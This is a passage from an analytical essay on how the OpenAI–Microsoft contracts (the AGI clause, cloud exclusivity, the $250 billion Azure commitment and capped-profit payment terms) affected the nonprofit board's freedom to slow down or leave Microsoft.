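In October 2025 the companies published the broad terms of a new version of their agreement. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its revenue share until the panel did so. It would keep its access to Research IP, the confidential methods used to develop models, until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

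That last change weakened the clause more than the panel did. Since 2019 the clause had been meant to keep Microsoft from having AGI. From October 2025 Microsoft would have AGI for up to seven years, and a verified declaration would instead end its exclusive rights and its income from OpenAI's sales. This made the clause mainly a financial term, and the companies dropped it six months later.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had announced the panel without publishing a definition of AGI, criteria for the experts to use or any indication of who they would be. Altman and Nadella then discussed the deal in a joint podcast but shared neither a definition nor a timeline, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

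Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reported that the power to declare AGI would pass from OpenAI's board to an expert panel set up jointly by the two companies. In the companies' own announcement, OpenAI makes the declaration and the panel verifies it. Under that arrangement, the panel could block a declaration but not make one, so OpenAI could put off the question indefinitely. Joint appointment would give Microsoft some influence over the result, but the announcement does not mention who appoints the panel. The announcement also refers to a declaration by "OpenAI", where the old website had named the board.

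The companies next mentioned the clause in a joint statement in February 2026, saying that the definition and process were unchanged. OpenAI (2026) had announced new funding that day, including a large investment by Amazon. The companies were reassuring people that the Amazon deal had not altered the October terms, so their statement is little evidence of whether the 2023 profit test had survived October. In April 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times report, explained the clause using the Charter's definition and did not mention profits, which is weak evidence that the profit test had been dropped by then.

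The AGI clause ended on 27 April 2026, though neither company said so explicitly. OpenAI wrote that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison inferred from this that the clause had ended. The Irish Times confirmed it, citing a person familiar with Microsoft's position.

### Declaring AGI on three different dates

The table shows what would probably have followed if the board had declared AGI in mid-2023, November 2025 or May 2026.

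| Date of declaration | Who must agree | What Microsoft loses | Do payments stop? | Does any training stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023, if the board's declaration was enough | The board alone, unless Microsoft sues | The system declared to be AGI, but not earlier models | Probably only those connected with that system | No |
| Mid-2023, if both tests applied | The board, and Microsoft or a court | Nothing until the system passes both tests | Not until then | No |
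| November 2025 | OpenAI and the expert panel | Its exclusive rights and Research IP; it keeps models and products through 2032 | The revenue share ends, perhaps gradually; cloud purchases continue | No |
| May 2026 | Nobody, because the declaration has no contractual effect | Nothing | No | No |

In mid-2023 the obvious candidate for AGI was GPT-4, released that March. To call it AGI, the board could have cited Microsoft's own scientists, who wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Musk later relied on this passage in his complaint against OpenAI, as reproduced by HackerNoon, to argue that OpenAI had already reached AGI and was hiding it for profit. But the words "yet still incomplete" would have been just as useful to Microsoft. In court, OpenAI argued that GPT-4 was only a step towards AGI. Its answer to Musk's later lawsuit described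 people hailing the model as a breakthrough "on the path to AGI" (OpenAI, 2025).

A dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft over the board's declaration would then have gone to people with no special ability to resolve it. When Musk first sued, the technology writer Siegler wrote that a trial would in effect require a jury that knew very little about the technology to define AGI. A fight with Microsoft would have raised the same question with far more money at stake, while OpenAI was still running its research on Microsoft's computers. With the profit test also in force, the board would have had to show that GPT-4 could produce about $100 billion in profits, which would have been very hard to argue in 2023.

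Conflicts of interest might also have kept some directors from voting. Directors with a financial stake could not vote on certain conflicts, and cutting off the largest investor looks like one of them. Brockman, one of the six directors, had a stake. If so, the decision would have been left to a handful of people, including two who had learned about ChatGPT from social media.

In November 2025, a declaration of AGI could not have taken effect until someone appointed the expert panel. If the experts had agreed with OpenAI, developers could have bought access to its models through any cloud provider. The 20 percent revenue share would also have ended, but OpenAI might still have had to pay amounts it already owed, because the companies had said that payments would now be spread over a longer period. Microsoft would have kept its shares and the $250 billion of cloud purchases OpenAI had just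 promised, since the announcement attached no AGI condition to either.

Reuters reports that Altman told a podcast late in 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. There is no sign that anyone treated this as a declaration under the contract. Nadella had already dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said that the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10 percent. A panel would have had trouble finding a test that both men accepted.

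In May 2026 the board could still have announced that OpenAI had built AGI, but this would not have changed Microsoft's licence, shares or revenue share. The announcement might have mattered a great deal to governments and the public.

As the last column of the table shows, on all three dates OpenAI could have declared AGI and started training a larger system the next day. Under the October 2025 terms, it would even have had more money to do so, because it would no longer have owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue.

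### Was the clause a safety brake?

The AGI clause restricted Microsoft, not OpenAI. It did limit who could use the most powerful systems, as people who see it as a safety measure can fairly say, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing them. Altman had earlier proposed restrictions on OpenAI itself. In October 2015, according to the exhibits listed by The Verge, he described a planned Safety Board to Musk as the "'second key' for releasing anything that could be dangerous". A month later he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Such a rule would have let the board block a dangerous release to any customer, whereas the AGI clause would have let OpenAI sell the same system to everyone except its largest investor.

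The clause also took effect very late. A system could be dangerous long before it outperformed people at most economically valuable work, for instance if it was unusually good at breaking into computers but poor at everything else. The board could not have used the clause to keep such a system from Microsoft. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project might apply two years before anyone built AGI, so the clause did not help with that either.

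The trigger was a matter of judgement. VentureBeat quoted an OpenAI blog post from February 2023 that called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". If that is right, AGI has no obvious start date, and the board would have had to choose one. Several incentives favoured an early date. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. Reuters cites a report in The Information that part of Amazon's investment in early 2026 might depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Before the clause disappeared, one declaration could perhaps have ended payments to Microsoft and released money from Amazon. Just after the October 2025 deal, Field (2025) wrote in *OpenAI has an AGI problem* that it put OpenAI under a new level of pressure to achieve AGI. The expert panel was a sensible safeguard against a premature declaration, but it was also a sign that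 Microsoft did not trust OpenAI's board to resist making one.

Microsoft had a strong incentive to argue that a system was less capable than OpenAI believed. That would have been a bad arrangement in the situation the clause was written for. If OpenAI's researchers thought they had built a system that could do most human jobs, OpenAI and its closest partner should have been sharing what they knew about its abilities. Instead, Microsoft's lawyers would have been collecting examples of its failures.

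The profit test was worse for the nonprofit because it made a decision about the mission depend on investors' returns. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the return in Microsoft's plans. If that $92 billion and the $100 billion in the test measure roughly the same thing, most of the profit that defined sufficient AGI would have gone to Microsoft. The board could have put the technology out of Microsoft's reach only when the technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft off.

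This would have been a particular problem for a board that wanted to hold a system back. Reuters asks whether anyone can measure economic value "without deployment in the real world", or when companies limit a system's use for ethical reasons. If directors thought a system was too dangerous to sell, they would have had to prove how much money it would make, without any sales as evidence, to keep it from Microsoft.

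One good argument on the other side is that the clause answered the founders' original worry, which was more about who would control AGI than how fast anyone built it. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever, who were worried about Musk, wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, according to a summary of their concerns by Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk. Altman told the jury that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", OPB reported. In October 2022 he described the for-profit to Musk as a way to raise money and still be able to "give the AGI to humanity". In May 2023 Musk worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". The clause was the contract term that dealt with this worry most directly, and for a time a separate ban on Microsoft building AGI supported it.

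Excluding Microsoft, however, would have left AGI with OpenAI's for-profit rather than with humanity, so the public would still have depended on the nonprofit's control of that company. The clause protected the public from only one possible owner, and it no longer did so by October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models made after AGI.

The other argument is that the clause gave OpenAI bargaining power even if nobody ever used it. Microsoft was putting OpenAI's technology into its main products but could not be sure it would still have access to the best of it in five years. A person familiar with the negotiations told reporters that OpenAI's executives had come to see the clause as a way to get a better contract. I think this is the strongest defence of the clause, but it justifies the clause only as a commercial asset, and the executives who hoped to trade it were not the directors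 who were meant to use it.

### The "Five Levels" paper

The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to keep its views about AGI vague. In July 2024 Fortune discussed the five-level scale OpenAI was using to describe its progress, which ran from chatbots to systems that could do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI considered itself close to Level 2. By that measure GPT-4 had been at Level 1 in mid-2023, so declaring AGI then would have looked absurd.

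WIRED reported in 2025 that OpenAI researchers had turned the idea into an unpublished paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". Some of WIRED's sources said the paper might have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, and so weakened its position with Microsoft. OpenAI described the scale as an early attempt at classification, not a scientific paper, which might be reason enough not to publish it. Both accounts could be true, and outsiders cannot tell how much the contract influenced the decision without knowing what OpenAI discussed internally.

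A public scale would have let Microsoft, or a judge, hold OpenAI to its own description of each level. Without one, the board had more freedom to choose when to declare AGI. Fortune had guessed a year earlier that OpenAI might keep its progress secret and then suddenly announce a breakthrough. Google researchers had published their own framework in 2023 and, according to Reuters, criticised OpenAI's definition for being neither concrete nor easy to observe. If OpenAI did hold the paper back for the sake of the negotiations, then a clause meant to protect the public from a badly handled AGI had made it harder for the public to see how close AGI was.

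### Why both companies gave it up

Microsoft's reasons are fairly clear. The person familiar with its position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Microsoft would have OpenAI's models without paying royalties, and a guaranteed share of revenue, "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". The same person complained of "constant drama" at OpenAI. The source was unnamed and was giving Microsoft's side of a deal it had just signed, but the published terms fit the description.

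The new terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud, capped its payments to Microsoft, and ended a dispute that was threatening its $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. The Irish Times reported that Microsoft had been considering legal action over the Amazon deal. OpenAI said the new terms removed "the bottlenecks". It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a fifth of its revenue depended on AGI, which had no agreed definition. Investors would have had to guess when OpenAI would declare AGI and whether the declaration would survive a challenge.

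Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague early versions led to long legal fights, so the market moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs often tie later payments to regulatory approval to avoid similar disputes. OpenAI and Microsoft could have looked for an equivalent, perhaps a fixed set of tests run by an outside body, but they chose dates instead, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for the licence.

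Altman had already told CNBC, after the Amazon deal, that AGI was a "near-term thing", so OpenAI was no longer signing agreements that ended when it arrived. In 2019 the clause had mattered little to Microsoft because AGI seemed remote. By 2026 both companies thought it might be close, and neither wanted a contract that depended on it.

Microsoft's willingness to give up exclusivity suggests that the clause was worth something, although the dispute over Amazon was also pushing the companies to settle. In exchange, OpenAI received commercial freedom for the for-profit. None of the reported terms gave the nonprofit's board a new power to replace the one it had lost.

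## Did exclusive cloud supply limit OpenAI's freedom to slow down or leave?

Exclusive supply made it hard for OpenAI to leave Microsoft, but it did not oblige OpenAI to keep growing. From July 2019 until January 2025, Microsoft was the only cloud company allowed to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI could still buy less from it. A promise to buy is a bigger obstacle to slowing down. OpenAI made its largest known promise to Microsoft in October 2025, when it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, which made slowing down more expensive. The same agreement made it easier for OpenAI to leave, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over new computing capacity.

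The cloud supply terms are easier to date than the AGI clause, because the companies announced them and Microsoft's executives discussed some of them with investors. The companies have not made public what OpenAI would owe for breaking them.

### Three restrictions and a promise to buy

Microsoft's exclusive supply covered the computers OpenAI used for research as well as for its products. On 21 January 2025, Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity over new capacity for a right of first refusal. It also said it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build more capacity, mainly for research and training. If OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to build computers for research, it was not free to leave.

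Under Microsoft's right of first refusal, OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft did not want to supply it, as heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft* explained. During the nine months it lasted, the right probably delayed OpenAI somewhat and gave Microsoft an early look at its expansion plans. But it applied only when OpenAI wanted more computing capacity, so a board that wanted less would never have triggered it.

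API exclusivity required OpenAI to serve its API customers from Azure, where developers' requests ran whether they bought access to the models from OpenAI or Microsoft. Neither company announced a separate start date for this restriction, and none was needed while Azure was OpenAI's only cloud. It became a distinct restriction in January 2025, when exclusive cloud supply ended but API exclusivity remained.

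In October 2025 the companies loosened the exclusivity, letting OpenAI offer products other than the API on any cloud and sell API access to American national security agencies whichever cloud they used. The announcement said the remaining exclusivity would last until AGI. A day later, Nadella told investors that it would last "until AGI or through 2030", according to the transcript published by Microsoft (2025). It ended in April 2026, although OpenAI's products must still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

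| Term | Dates | Did it limit slowing down? | Did it limit changing supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive supply | July 2019 to January 2025, when it ended for new capacity | No | Yes |
| Right of first refusal | January to October 2025 | No | Yes, if Microsoft wanted to supply the capacity |
| API exclusivity | In practice, for as long as Azure was the only cloud; loosened in October 2025; ended in April 2026 | No | Yes, for serving customers |
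| $250 billion purchase commitment | From October 2025; end date not public | Possibly, depending on minimum payments that are not public | Partly, because OpenAI would presumably still owe the money |

Limits on joint development with other companies mattered for the Charter's promise to help a safer project. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it "can now jointly develop some products with third parties", which implies that Microsoft could previously prevent or limit this. Any API product from such work still had to run on Azure. It is unclear whether these limits would have covered joint safety research that produced nothing to sell. But if OpenAI had wanted to merge its efforts with a laboratory that used Google's cloud, it would have needed to talk to Microsoft first.

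Exclusive supply may have slowed OpenAI down. The relationship became tenser as OpenAI's need for computing outgrew what Microsoft could provide, according to *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, a report by the Argentine outlet Ámbito. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it was short of AI capacity. Anyone who thinks OpenAI was moving too fast might see some benefit in the restriction. But Microsoft, not the nonprofit's board, decided how much computing to supply, and it did so for commercial reasons. When Microsoft loosened its exclusivity in January 2025, OpenAI could expand faster. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project announced the same day.

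### What leaving Microsoft would have cost

The best official study of these arrangements is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection regulator. In January 2024, the FTC had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and the AI company Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships.

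The staff described "circular spending," in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer and the developer promises to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. This makes the investment less risky for the cloud company. It also ties the developer to its investor, because the developer could lose future investment as well as its discounts if it moved its computing elsewhere.

The staff also described technical reasons why a developer might struggle to leave. Software written for one maker's AI chips may not work on another's. Cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, and AI developers have enormous amounts of it. In 2020 Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI to train its models. The staff worried that other developers would find it hard to adapt to that machine, and OpenAI would presumably have had some trouble adapting its work to a different one.

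In late 2023 AI chips were so scarce that developers were waiting months to rent them from the big cloud companies, and one told reporters that it was "literally not possible" to get access without an existing contract or payment in advance. OpenAI would have had difficulty replacing Microsoft then even if no contract had prevented it, which supports the view that money and computers were the real limits on the nonprofit. But exclusivity also stopped OpenAI from gradually building up a second supplier so that it could leave later.

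The study is less informative about the Microsoft contract in particular, because the staff anonymised or blacked out most of what the companies told them and readers usually cannot tell which partnership a finding describes. They gave OpenAI's spending commitment only as "billions", from press reports, while the figures for Anthropic were at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they mostly wrote about what the partnerships "could" do. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, went a little further, saying the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in", according to PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships*. Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity four days after the FTC published the study, so the study describes the arrangement at its most restrictive.

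### The $250 billion commitment

Neither company has published the length, minimum payments or exit terms of the October 2025 commitment. OpenAI's announcement gave the sum and called it "incremental", meaning on top of what OpenAI had already promised. Those earlier promises included a "new, large Azure commitment" that Microsoft mentioned in January 2025 without giving a figure.

Microsoft's backlog of contracted revenue that it has not yet earned was $392 billion at the end of September 2025, just before the deal. Three months later it was $625 billion, and about 45 percent of that, or about $280 billion, came from OpenAI (Microsoft, 2026).

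Hood told investors that OpenAI's commitment reflected "multi-year demand needs". She said the whole backlog had an average duration of about two and a half years, up from about two years before the deal. If the other customers' contracts still averaged two years, OpenAI's would average a little over three. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded, and an average of three years could include payments due well into the 2030s.

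American accounting rules generally exclude from a company's backlog any purchases that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. Microsoft appears to have counted most or all of OpenAI's commitment in its backlog, so OpenAI probably cannot cancel without paying a penalty. That penalty could be anything from a modest fee to the full amount.

The missing terms determine how much the commitment restricts the board. Spread evenly, $250 billion would be $50 billion a year over five years or $25 billion a year over ten. If the contract sets a yearly minimum, OpenAI would have to pay for unused computers during a long pause. If it only requires OpenAI to spend the total by some final date, OpenAI could pause for a year and catch up later, so the commitment would hardly restrict a short pause.

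The commitment is also to buy cloud services, and the FTC staff found that developers could spend such money on training, running finished models for customers, or storage. OpenAI could therefore stop training a new system and use the same computers to answer ChatGPT users' questions, provided that it had enough users and the machines suited the work. A pause in training alone might cost little under this contract, and OpenAI did pause some training in 2026. The contract would constrain the board more if the board wanted to shrink the company or withdrew products that used a lot of computing.

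Microsoft might also agree to let OpenAI buy less. An unnamed cloud company in the FTC study wrote internally that its partner's commitment carried little risk because the cloud company could resell the computers or use them itself. In January 2026 Hood said that customers wanted more computing than Microsoft could supply, so Microsoft would probably lose little if OpenAI cut back.

That reassurance is weaker if the nonprofit's board wants to slow down because it has found evidence that advanced AI is dangerous, which would be its strongest reason to do so. Such evidence would probably worry other AI companies and governments too. If they all cut back at once, Microsoft would have few buyers for the spare computers and good reason to hold OpenAI to its contract.

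### The dispute over Frontier

In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that in return, Amazon's cloud business would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). As part of the deal, OpenAI also planned to use two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

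API exclusivity still applied. Under the October 2025 terms, API products developed with another company had to run on Azure, while other products could run anywhere. Frontier did not fit easily into either category because a company that uses an AI agent sees a finished product, but the agent works by sending repeated requests to a model, much as a developer's software does through the API.

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on the day of the Amazon announcement that their agreements had always allowed collaborations like the one with Amazon. But they also said that Azure would continue to host Frontier and remain the exclusive cloud for "stateless" API requests, including any that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. A stateless request contains everything the model needs to answer it, and the service does not remember it afterwards. An agent that works on a task for hours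 needs some kind of memory, so the word "stateless" may have left room for Amazon to run services that keep that memory. The October announcement had not made this distinction.

Taken literally, the statement meant that Amazon would be selling a product that ran on its biggest competitor's computers. Without seeing the contract's wording, outsiders cannot tell whether the Amazon deal breached it. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over a possible breach, but Foley notes that it never sued.

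The April 2026 agreement settled the dispute by ending API exclusivity, and The Irish Times expected this to let Frontier onto Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would include sales on rival clouds.

Microsoft used its right as leverage in bargaining but chose not to stop OpenAI with it, and never tested it in court. The possibility of a lawsuit was a serious threat to OpenAI, which was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it probably helped Microsoft get concessions. But OpenAI got what it wanted within about two months. Foley suggests that in the April deal Microsoft approved what was already happening, since OpenAI had agreed to use Google's cloud the previous summer and had already signed with Amazon.

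A nonprofit board that wanted to leave Microsoft for safety reasons would have been in a weaker position than OpenAI was in this dispute. OpenAI had $50 billion from Amazon to gain from a settlement, and it could offer Microsoft a share of the extra sales. A board that wanted to move to a more cautious partner or help a rival project would have had no new revenue to share. The dispute is also weak evidence about OpenAI's freedom to slow down. Microsoft objected to OpenAI's plan to sell more products in more places, and API exclusivity would have given it no grounds to object if OpenAI had sold fewer.

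### Was the dependence temporary?

The obvious reply to the concern about exclusive supply is that OpenAI had arrangements with Oracle, Google and Amazon by the spring of 2026. Microsoft and OpenAI also said in February that OpenAI was free to commit to computing elsewhere. If the nonprofit depended on one supplier only until OpenAI was big enough to attract others, then exclusivity was part of what it took to get started.

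This is largely true, but OpenAI seems to have paid to get out. The companies announced the $250 billion commitment and the end of the right of first refusal in the same sentence, which suggests that OpenAI made the commitment in exchange for ending the right. Microsoft also took more than five years to loosen exclusive supply. Throughout that time, including when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the directors oversaw a company with no second cloud to fall back on.

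In March 2026, OpenAI was still warning prospective investors about its dependence on Microsoft. A Reuters story in Deccan Herald, based on a CNBC report, quotes an investor document in which OpenAI described Microsoft as the source of "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". The document warned that OpenAI's business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, or if OpenAI failed to find enough other partners. OpenAI told Reuters that this was a standard legal risk factor, and companies do list almost every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, so I don't read the warning as a sign that OpenAI expected trouble. Still, OpenAI had no reason to invent a dependence that would put investors off, and it gave the warning five months after the right of first refusal ended.

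Microsoft's income from OpenAI has also grown since then. In the quarter ending 30 September 2026, it earned $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, nearly 11 percent of its total revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That rate would bring in $40 billion a year, compared with $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. Microsoft does not separate Azure sales from its share of OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI's use of Azure may have grown more slowly than the total. The figures also don't show what proportion of its computing OpenAI now buys from Microsoft. OpenAI has more suppliers than it did, but Microsoft's accounts don't show it moving away from Microsoft.

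### Would several suppliers make it easier to slow down?

Having several suppliers makes it easier to leave any one of them, but how far a customer can cut total spending depends on its combined minimum payments, not on how many suppliers it has. Suppose OpenAI planned to spend $100 billion a year on computing. If it had promised one supplier at least $60 billion, it could cut $40 billion without penalty. If it had promised three suppliers at least $30 billion each, it could cut only $10 billion. If it had promised those three at least $10 billion each, it could cut $70 billion. The minimum payments in OpenAI's real contracts aren't publicly known, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how much it could cut.

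OpenAI cut its intended spending on computing by 2030 from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends*. Its finance chief had reportedly said that she didn't see how it could afford what it had promised. So a large part of the $1.4 trillion was either not binding or open to renegotiation, which is encouraging for a board that might want to slow down. But OpenAI made the cut for financial rather than safety reasons, and $600 billion is still a huge amount. The lower figure also depends on its revenue reaching $280 billion a year by 2030.

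The cut to OpenAI's spending plan made the Microsoft commitment a larger share of it. The $250 billion was about 18 percent of the original plan and is about 42 percent of the smaller one, if OpenAI has to spend all of it by 2030. OpenAI could first drop less binding plans with other suppliers, but further cuts would eventually conflict with the Azure contract. There is no sign that the April 2026 agreement reduced the commitment. Microsoft did not mention it in its announcement, and the company's total backlog, which covers all its customers, rose to $678 billion by the end of June, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*.

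More suppliers could also put more competitive pressure on OpenAI. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, pointed out that Microsoft can now choose the best models from several companies, while OpenAI has to be the best to attract cloud providers. Microsoft already sells Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's. When one cloud company depended on OpenAI's models, it had some reason to wait if OpenAI delayed a release, but a company that sells several laboratories' models can promote a rival's instead.

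With a single supplier, a board that wanted to slow down would have had one contract to renegotiate, with a partner that knew OpenAI well and had billions invested in its survival. Now that OpenAI has several suppliers, the board would need each of them to accept less spending, and Amazon and Microsoft might each refuse unless the other agreed first. But no single supplier could now retaliate by threatening to leave OpenAI without computers, as Microsoft could have done before 2025.

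## Did the payment terms make delay costly?

The payment terms made delay costly to the nonprofit, but only by reducing money it might have received many years later. From 2025, each year that OpenAI put off paying its investors would have added at least a fifth to what they were due, and the nonprofit would get most of its money only after they were paid. But no known term set a date for paying Microsoft, and its revenue share was a percentage of OpenAI's sales, so those payments fell whenever sales did. OpenAI seems to have felt more pressure in 2022, when Altman told employees that Microsoft's next investment depended on meeting a sales target. No publicly known contract includes that target.

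The main sums come from sworn testimony, given in open court when Musk's lawyers questioned witnesses about the payment terms. Some details about the order of payment come only from press reports.

### The order of payment

Before October 2025, the nonprofit's main claim was to the profits left after investors reached their profit caps. The best primary source for this order of payment is OpenAI's March 2019 announcement, under which "any excess returns" went to the nonprofit.

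The nonprofit was last in line to be paid because investors were risking their cash, and few would have accepted a claim that ranked behind a charity's. OpenAI also expected the last claim to be the most valuable, because it thought that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff.

First-round investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and the caps for later investors were well below that. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". Microsoft's figures fit that description, since a return of $92 billion on $13 billion is about seven times the investment.

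In an email of 14 July 2019, which GeekWire found in the court files, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Hood, wrote that the cap was "actually larger than 90% of public companies", presumably meaning their market value. She was not sure that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The caps would have limited investors a good deal at the $852 billion valuation OpenAI has since reached, but in 2019 it was reasonable to think that OpenAI would never grow large enough for them to matter. Hood added that the number was "Sam's call on his cap", so she at least did not think Microsoft had set it.

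The nonprofit also had a small claim alongside the investors' claims. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who appeared for Musk. He said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay everyone their target redemption amount, the total return due under the caps. Microsoft's target was $92 billion. The nonprofit's was $6.08 billion, or 2.22 percent of the total, and it would also receive whatever remained after all the targets were met. The $100 billion in the reported test for sufficient AGI seems to have left out many of these claims.

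Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. By the agreement's figures, it was worth over 200 times as much, since Microsoft committed $13 billion and the nonprofit contributed intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. The nonprofit received 100 times the value of what it put in, the same multiple as OpenAI's first investors. A stronger version of his objection is that $60.8 million was a very low price for the technology the whole company was built on. The comparison also leaves out the nonprofit's claim on the remainder, which was supposed to be its main reward.

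The order in which investors would be paid is less certain. Global Venturing's *Tech's greatest deal had been YouTube by Sequoia* summarises terms under discussion that The Information reported early in 2023. OpenAI would pay back its first investors, then give Microsoft 75 percent of profits until Microsoft had recovered its investment, then 49 percent until Microsoft reached its cap. The Paypers' *Microsoft in talks to invest USD 10 bln in OpenAI* (2023) gives the later split as 49 percent for Microsoft, 49 percent for other investors and 2 percent for the nonprofit, which is close to the share Schizer described. If the final contract kept these percentages, then after repaying its first investors OpenAI would have had to distribute nearly $180 billion before Microsoft received $92 billion.

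The nonprofit probably could not have moved itself ahead in the order of payment, because OpenAI's June 2019 memo on Microsoft's approval rights lists distributions to partners among the Major Decisions.

### A target that grew by a fifth each year

The $92 billion target comes from a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent to its board in January 2023. According to a footnote, the target would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. Luciano-Adams adds that it would also rise with inflation. The press reported the yearly increase in 2023, but according to the forum post on profit caps, OpenAI had not acknowledged it.

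Leaving inflation aside, increases of 20 percent a year would have raised Microsoft's target from $92 billion to about $132 billion after two years and about $191 billion after four. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, correctly told the court that the target would have more than doubled in less than four years. At that rate, it would have doubled in about three years and ten months.

Schizer testified that these increases would have reduced what remained for the nonprofit. The table shows how much less it would have received if OpenAI had distributed a fixed $500 billion or $1 trillion after different waits. It assumes that every investor's target grew at the same rate as Microsoft's. It leaves out inflation and anyone who invested after the 2023 agreement.

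| Years of increases | Microsoft's target | All targets together | Left for the nonprofit from $500 billion | Left for the nonprofit from $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $92 billion | $275 billion | $225 billion | $725 billion |
| One | $110 billion | $330 billion | $170 billion | $670 billion |
| Two | $132 billion | $396 billion | $104 billion | $604 billion |
| Three | $159 billion | $475 billion | $25 billion | $525 billion |
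| Four | $191 billion | $570 billion | Nothing | $430 billion |

With $500 billion to distribute, a four-year delay would have eliminated the remainder, and the nonprofit might not have received even its own small target. With $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have lost about two-fifths of the remainder.

These losses are based on OpenAI's value staying the same while it waited, but its value was growing far faster than 20 percent a year. The Paypers mentions talks in January 2023 that valued OpenAI at about $29 billion, and by October 2025 its valuation was $500 billion. Growth that fast could easily have exceeded the increases, and the nonprofit's remainder would have grown too. The increases would have hurt most if growth had stalled, which a long pause in training or a decision to withhold products might have caused.

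Some of the growth in Microsoft's target would have happened even without any delay. In late 2024 OpenAI reportedly did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029, and by then the target would have been around $191 billion. Each further year would have added nearly $40 billion, about three times the total Microsoft had promised to invest.

The yearly increase in the cap should have made Microsoft more patient. An investor with a fixed cap has a reason to want quick profits, because a fixed sum is worth less the longer the investor waits for it. The increase would have compensated Microsoft for waiting, at the expense of the nonprofit, whose board was supposed to decide how fast OpenAI should go.

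How much the cost of delay should have mattered to a board depends on how large it expected OpenAI to become. thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion if AGI arrives. In that case, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent, and most of the rest would have gone to the nonprofit. Even after four years of increases, all the targets together would have been under 2 percent of that value. The figure is too speculative to plan around, but a board that delayed because it thought AGI was close would also have had reason to expect enormous profits, so the increases would have mattered little to it. They would have mattered more to a board worried about an ordinary product from a company worth a few hundred billion dollars.

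The increases applied for less than a year. In October 2025 the companies exchanged the caps for shares, whose value could fall as well as rise. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, said that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He also said it would receive more shares when the for-profit reached a valuation milestone, which gives the nonprofit's board a new financial reason to want growth.

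### Could Microsoft demand payment?

OpenAI does not appear to have had a deadline for paying a target redemption amount, as it would have with an ordinary debt. The best primary evidence is the 2023 company agreement of Aestas, LLC, a vehicle for investing in OpenAI. It opens with a notice that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to do so. OpenAI could put all its cash flow back into research "without any obligation to the Members" (the investors).

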